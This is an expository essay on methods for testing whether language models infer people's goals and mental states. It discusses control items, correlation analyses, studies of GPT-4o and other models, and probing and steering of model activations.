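Suppose a parcel-sorting machine has a lever and a lamp. The lever sends a parcel to the left chute when the lamp is red and to the right chute when it is green. A button reverses these directions. Dana knows all this. For each story, the tester randomly assigns the colours to the chutes, so the model can't have learned the answer from its training text. In every version below, the lamp is red, and the machine jams and the parcel falls on the floor. The tester then asks what Dana was most likely trying to do.

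| What happens | Naming the chute listed for the lamp's colour | Naming what the lever would normally have done | Inferring Dana's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana pushes the lever | Left chute | Left chute | Left chute |
| Dana presses the button, then pushes the lever | Left chute | Right chute | Right chute |
| Dana stretches across to a pen, and a sleeve catches the lever | Left chute | Left chute | Get the pen |

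A model that passes only the first version could be using any of the three methods. Passing the second rules out matching the colour with a chute, and passing the third rules out naming the lever's normal effect. The model might still just be switching sides whenever a story mentions the button. The tester can check this by having Dana press the button twice, which makes the left chute correct again.

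The series of controls has a natural end. To keep producing the right answers, the critic's rule has to take account of more and more of Dana's actions and circumstances. A rule that did this for any new scene would be a way of inferring goals. The critic and the tester would then have nothing left to disagree about, unless the tester claimed that the model also attributes mental states.

Mistakes can also help distinguish between mechanisms. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend examining a subject's whole pattern of errors, limits and biases, which they call its "signature", instead of just counting successes. If a model weighs Ana's movements against the usual place for a cup, it should make more mistakes when her goal is more unusual and fewer when she tries a second time. A model that only names the usual place would not improve after her second attempt.

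A tester who favors the richer explanation, that the model infers goals, should also say beforehand which items the model should get right and what result would count against that explanation. If two mechanisms predict the same answers on every item, as the two food-storing programs did across 28 experiments, the tester should report both without choosing between them.

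## Evidence from related tasks and from inside the model

The parcel-machine stories test rival explanations by varying a single task. A tester can also check whether the model's score on that task is consistent with its results on other tests, and whether the goal the model names can be detected in its internal activity.

### Tests that should agree and tests that shouldn't

Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability. If a model infers goals, it should do well on failed-attempt stories, animations and tasks that require helping someone. Discriminant evidence shows that a test doesn't merely measure something else, such as reading skill. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, test X correlated with an existing anxiety scale (convergent evidence) and had almost no correlation with social class (discriminant evidence).

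Both are hard to get by comparing language models, because stronger models do better at nearly everything. Suppose 30 models take two goal tests, A and B, and a reading test, R. The scores on A and B correlate at 0.80, which looks like good convergent evidence, but each also correlates at 0.85 with R. A standard formula estimates how far A and B would still agree among models that read equally well:

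(r(AB) − r(AR) × r(BR)) / √((1 − r(AR)²) × (1 − r(BR)²))

The correlation between the goal tests is 0.28 after controlling for reading skill, so most of their agreement could come from reading skill. If each goal test correlated at only 0.40 with reading, the controlled correlation would be 0.76.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) provides some evidence of both kinds from a text game given to 28 models. Characters move objects between containers while others leave and return. One character must then name what is in a container, and earns a point for their team if right. The model can spend half a point to tell someone what it knows or to ask for information, or it can pass for free. It should inform a teammate who would otherwise be wrong, and keep quiet if the teammate already knows or the person answering is an opponent.

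Among models that had to answer without reasoning first, scores on the tasks about other players were generally positively correlated. Scores on a task about the model's own ignorance correlated with none of them. No model did much better than chance on that task, so its scores had little real variation, and the lack of correlation is only weak evidence that it measures a different ability.

The longer versions of the stories are more informative. Adding irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects on these models' scores. Adding changes in what a character knew or believed, while keeping the number of events the same, lowered their scores. If the models had only struggled with long texts, the irrelevant events should have lowered their scores too. But all the tasks use the same rooms, objects and possible answers, so their results may agree partly because they share a format. The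 model is also told in the rules who is on whose team, so it never has to infer a goal from an action.

### One decision in two settings

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single model's answers converged across settings. They reasoned that a model with a general theory of how minds produce actions should apply it the same way in any setting, so they wrote the same decision problem in two settings.

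In the container task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket".

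In the film task, someone at a foreign festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both, and the person has beliefs about the genres but doesn't know them. Waiting replaces walking, and every situation in one task has an exact counterpart in the other.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that, like inverse planning, assumes people weigh what they want against the effort of getting it. They also tried versions of the program that left out beliefs, desires or effort. In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions matched those of the full program best, though less closely in the film task.

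This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the full program answers "box" 85% of the time. Jason has a reason to cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the nearer box doesn't, which is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. Still, GPT-4o agreed more with the full program than with a rule that always answers "box", so it wasn't simply naming the nearer container.

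If GPT-4o had one general theory, its answers in one task should have predicted its answers in the other almost perfectly.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from desires and the action | 0.78 |
| The desires, from beliefs and the action | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

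The 0.18 matters most for goal understanding, because working out what Jason likes from the container he opens is the closest of the four to inferring a goal. But poor inference may not be the only reason the figure is so low. If Jason thinks both containers hold only apples, he should open the box whatever his tastes, so they can't be inferred from his choice. The same is true for five of the nine possible pairs of beliefs. In those cases GPT-4o can only use its prior, which may reasonably be that more people like apples than like romance films.

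The 0.78 figure may be too high. The prompts stated what the containers really held, so a model that assumed Jason's beliefs were correct would give matching answers in both tasks without using his action.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were consistent within each task. For example, if GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk past a box of apples when he dislikes apples, then learning that he did walk past should make it more confident that he dislikes them. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer given its own predictions, and its actual inferences didn't match.

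A second, more lenient check gave GPT-4o its own earlier inferences, such as that Jason dislikes apples, and tested whether it would predict the action he had taken. GPT-4o fell short on this check too, in both tasks. The check is fair because a model could pass with a theory of mind quite unlike a human one, as long as it used the same theory for prediction and inference. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but this goes too far, because they could be related without being fully consistent.

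The study tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, at its default settings. No people took both tasks. The program treats a 90-minute wait the same as a 50-step walk, but people might mind the wait much more, so nobody knows how closely their answers on the two tasks would match. There doesn't seem to be a published replication with newer models. The design is well worth reusing, preferably with people as a comparison group and without the situations in which the action reveals nothing.

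### Knowing what someone will do and acting on it

Newer studies have asked whether models use what they can correctly report about other people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it "functional" theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the first. Researchers can't assume that a language model that predicts an opponent's move will use the prediction, as they usually can with a person.

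In the paper's simplest experiment, Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model, played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. It predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1, so random play averages about 1 point per round less than perfect play. Llama-2 averaged 0.97 less than perfect play, which is hardly better than random. If it had always played the move that beats its own prediction, it would have averaged only 0.05 less.

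A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It earned only 0.07 points per round less than perfect play but predicted 64% of its opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues conclude that predicting well does not imply playing well, or vice versa. But predicting that someone who has played rock 50 times will play it again requires only continuing a pattern. Llama-2's 96.8% prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it understood its opponent, let alone what the opponent wanted.

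More recent models play much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning to opponents of varying sophistication and outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors. The study also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2 points as the employee, and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. Yet its predictions were worse than chance, so a player's results can improve without a better understanding of the opponent.

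Models show a similar gap on stories. In an example from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary carries it to the supermarket cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the knowledge questions correctly, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the reasonableness questions. Guessing would give 50% on each, so GPT-5's below-chance score on reasonableness means it tended to judge people by what the reader knows.

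Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knows raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. The model could evidently use the information when reminded of it, but the reminder is also a hint that Mary's knowledge matters.

The size of this gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on SimpleToM's knowledge questions and 28.9% on its behaviour questions. Gu and colleagues report 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The gap is about 70 points in the first study and about 50 in the second, presumably because the researchers presented or scored the questions differently.

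A model can also fail to act on a belief for reasons unrelated to understanding people. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models scheduled five meetings among five people, each with a different idea of who was free. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly worked out what everyone believed, but it made the best plan given those beliefs in only 67.9% of the same cases. When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, it still made the best plan only about 80% of the time, so much of its trouble was with scheduling. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plan every time, with or without being given the beliefs.

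A correct action doesn't show that the model understood everyone involved, either. In household tasks from the same study, a small Qwen model chose the right place to find an object 145 times, and every time it was wrong about something that someone in the scene believed. A tester who wants to know why a model fails to help Ana can use the study's control by telling the model that she wants the cup on the shelf. If it still doesn't help, the failure isn't due to goal inference alone.

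*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Seven leading models worked in teams in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about each other's knowledge, but none completed any task in all three attempts.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 45% is an average over single attempts, while the zero counts only three successes in a row. On single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks. The researchers also built the hard set mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro was better at acting than at reporting, completing 39.2% of the tasks but answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

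### What a probe can read

With open-weight models, researchers can look for a goal in the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes or does. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

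score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. To look for Ana's goal, a tester could record the activations for many scenes and adjust the weights until the score is positive when she wants the shelf and negative when she wants the bin. The tester would then try the probe on scenes that were not used to adjust the weights.

Kwon's probes for whether the sender of a message wanted appreciation or criticism had useful controls. Both kinds of message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and only the sentence before them showed what the sender wanted. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on an eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about chance. The probe scored 74% on an early layer of a small Qwen model and 100% on a later one, which suggests that the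 model was computing something about the message as a whole.

Those senders said what they wanted, so the model had little to infer. In a harder version, the sender mentioned only that the object was a present for their mother or was going into their portfolio. Probes identified the implied wish in 87% to 95% of cases across six models. A baseline that only counted words reached 65%, so the wording explained some of the probes' success but probably not all of it. The evidence for the sender's goal was still what they said about the object, and the task included no failed attempts to do something.

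A probe may decode a goal from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that goal to answer. Activations contain much information about a text that may not affect a particular answer. A probe could probably learn to decode the colour of Ana's cup, for example, even if the colour had no effect on what the model says about her goal. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the goal, such as the place the text mentioned last. Probes therefore need the same controls as written answers. For instance, a probe trained on successful attempts should still identify the goal when the cup lands in the wrong place.

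### What steering adds

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. The researcher picks a direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and adds some multiple of it while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

α sets the strength of the push. Pushing the small Qwen model along a direction related to Kwon's probe raised the share of replies that respected a wish for appreciation from 65% to 98%. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect on how much feedback the model gave.

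Steering had almost no effect at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, and worked only from about layer 28 onwards. Therefore, the layer where researchers can most easily read a goal is not necessarily the layer where changing it affects the reply.

It is also unclear whether the successful direction represents the sender's wish. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that asked for blunt criticism, two Qwen models nearly stopped giving any. One gave feedback in 77% of its replies before steering and 7% afterwards. Kwon argues that the direction does more than turn criticism on or off, because it barely overlaps with the direction that best separates critical replies from appreciative ones. That is reasonable evidence, but steering that makes a model ignore an explicit request changes more than its understanding of an unspoken wish.

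*CoSToM* (2026) first locates the layers that carry information about mental states, including how much each character wants food, water or firewood. It then adjusts the activations to steer the model towards correct answers. If the model improves, the adjustment may have supplied information that the model had not inferred without it.

Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used steering to raise a small Gemma model's accuracy on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes, they found more activity related to emotion and less related to analysis in the steered model, and they concluded that emotional processing was responsible for the improvement. But steering changed many things at once, so to support that conclusion they would need to change the emotional activity alone and see whether accuracy still rose.

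### The same verdict with different motives

Two recent studies examine the processes behind language models' humanlike judgments. Both use a scenario in which a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people. The models' average ratings of the physician's character correlated with one group's at 0.90 to 0.95. These correlations are weak evidence of agreement because the story had only four versions. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, for example, correlated at 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

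On a six-point scale, the models rated the physician's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. People rated the wish to help equally strong whether or not the physician reported the fraud. Every model rated it stronger when the physician reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

The story never gives the physician's motive, so the models aren't necessarily wrong, and people may be too suspicious. But a tester who compared only the character ratings would miss the disagreement. A model this inclined to assume good motives may also do badly on scenes with unkind goals, like the one in which Ana tries to pour coffee over Ben's papers.

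Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used probes to test whether a model internally represents motives that its ratings don't reflect. They read the activations of Gemma 4 12B just before it gave each rating, then put the probe's reading and the rating on the same scale. A value of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state an opposing motive. The table shows the results when the physician went to the authorities.

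| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the model's ratings didn't differ reliably from the probe's readings, so there was no sign that the model represented suspicions it didn't report. For duty and concern, the ratings were much higher than the readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more virtuous motives than it represents internally.

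This conclusion assumes that the probes detect most of what the model represents about motives. In one check, the researchers added a sentence that made the physician and the colleague rivals for a job. The self-interest rating rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. Either the model gave a higher rating without representing the motive, or it represented the motive in a form the probe couldn't detect. The same could be true of duty and concern.

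The model can attribute malice when the story provides a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, it completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" with a hostile motive at most 1% of the time. After the researchers added a grudge, it did so in 55% to 93% of cases, depending on the version of the story. Four current Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings of the physician, but Wu and Shi had no access to those models' activations, so they couldn't check whether the cause was the same.

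Wu and Shi also steered the model along a direction for the wish to harm until its ratings of that motive matched people's. Its ratings of self-interest and its already inflated ratings of concern for others also rose, so the direction evidently represented something broader than one motive.

A tester who steers a model on a goal task should therefore also ask about things other than the goal. Suppose Ana reaches across to the bin twice, the cup lands on the floor, and Ben puts a plate in a drawer. The tester steers the model's activations towards "Ana wants the shelf" and asks three questions.

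| Question | If the direction carries Ana's goal | If it only makes the shelf more prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Ana trying to put the cup? | The shelf | The shelf |
| Where did the cup land? | The floor | Often the shelf |
| Where did Ben want the plate? | The drawer | Often the shelf |

Only the last two questions distinguish between the explanations. Even the pattern in the middle column would show only that the direction can change the model's answer about Ana. To find out whether the model normally relies on it, the tester should also remove the direction from the activations in ordinary scenes and see whether the model gets worse at naming goals while still correctly reporting where things landed.
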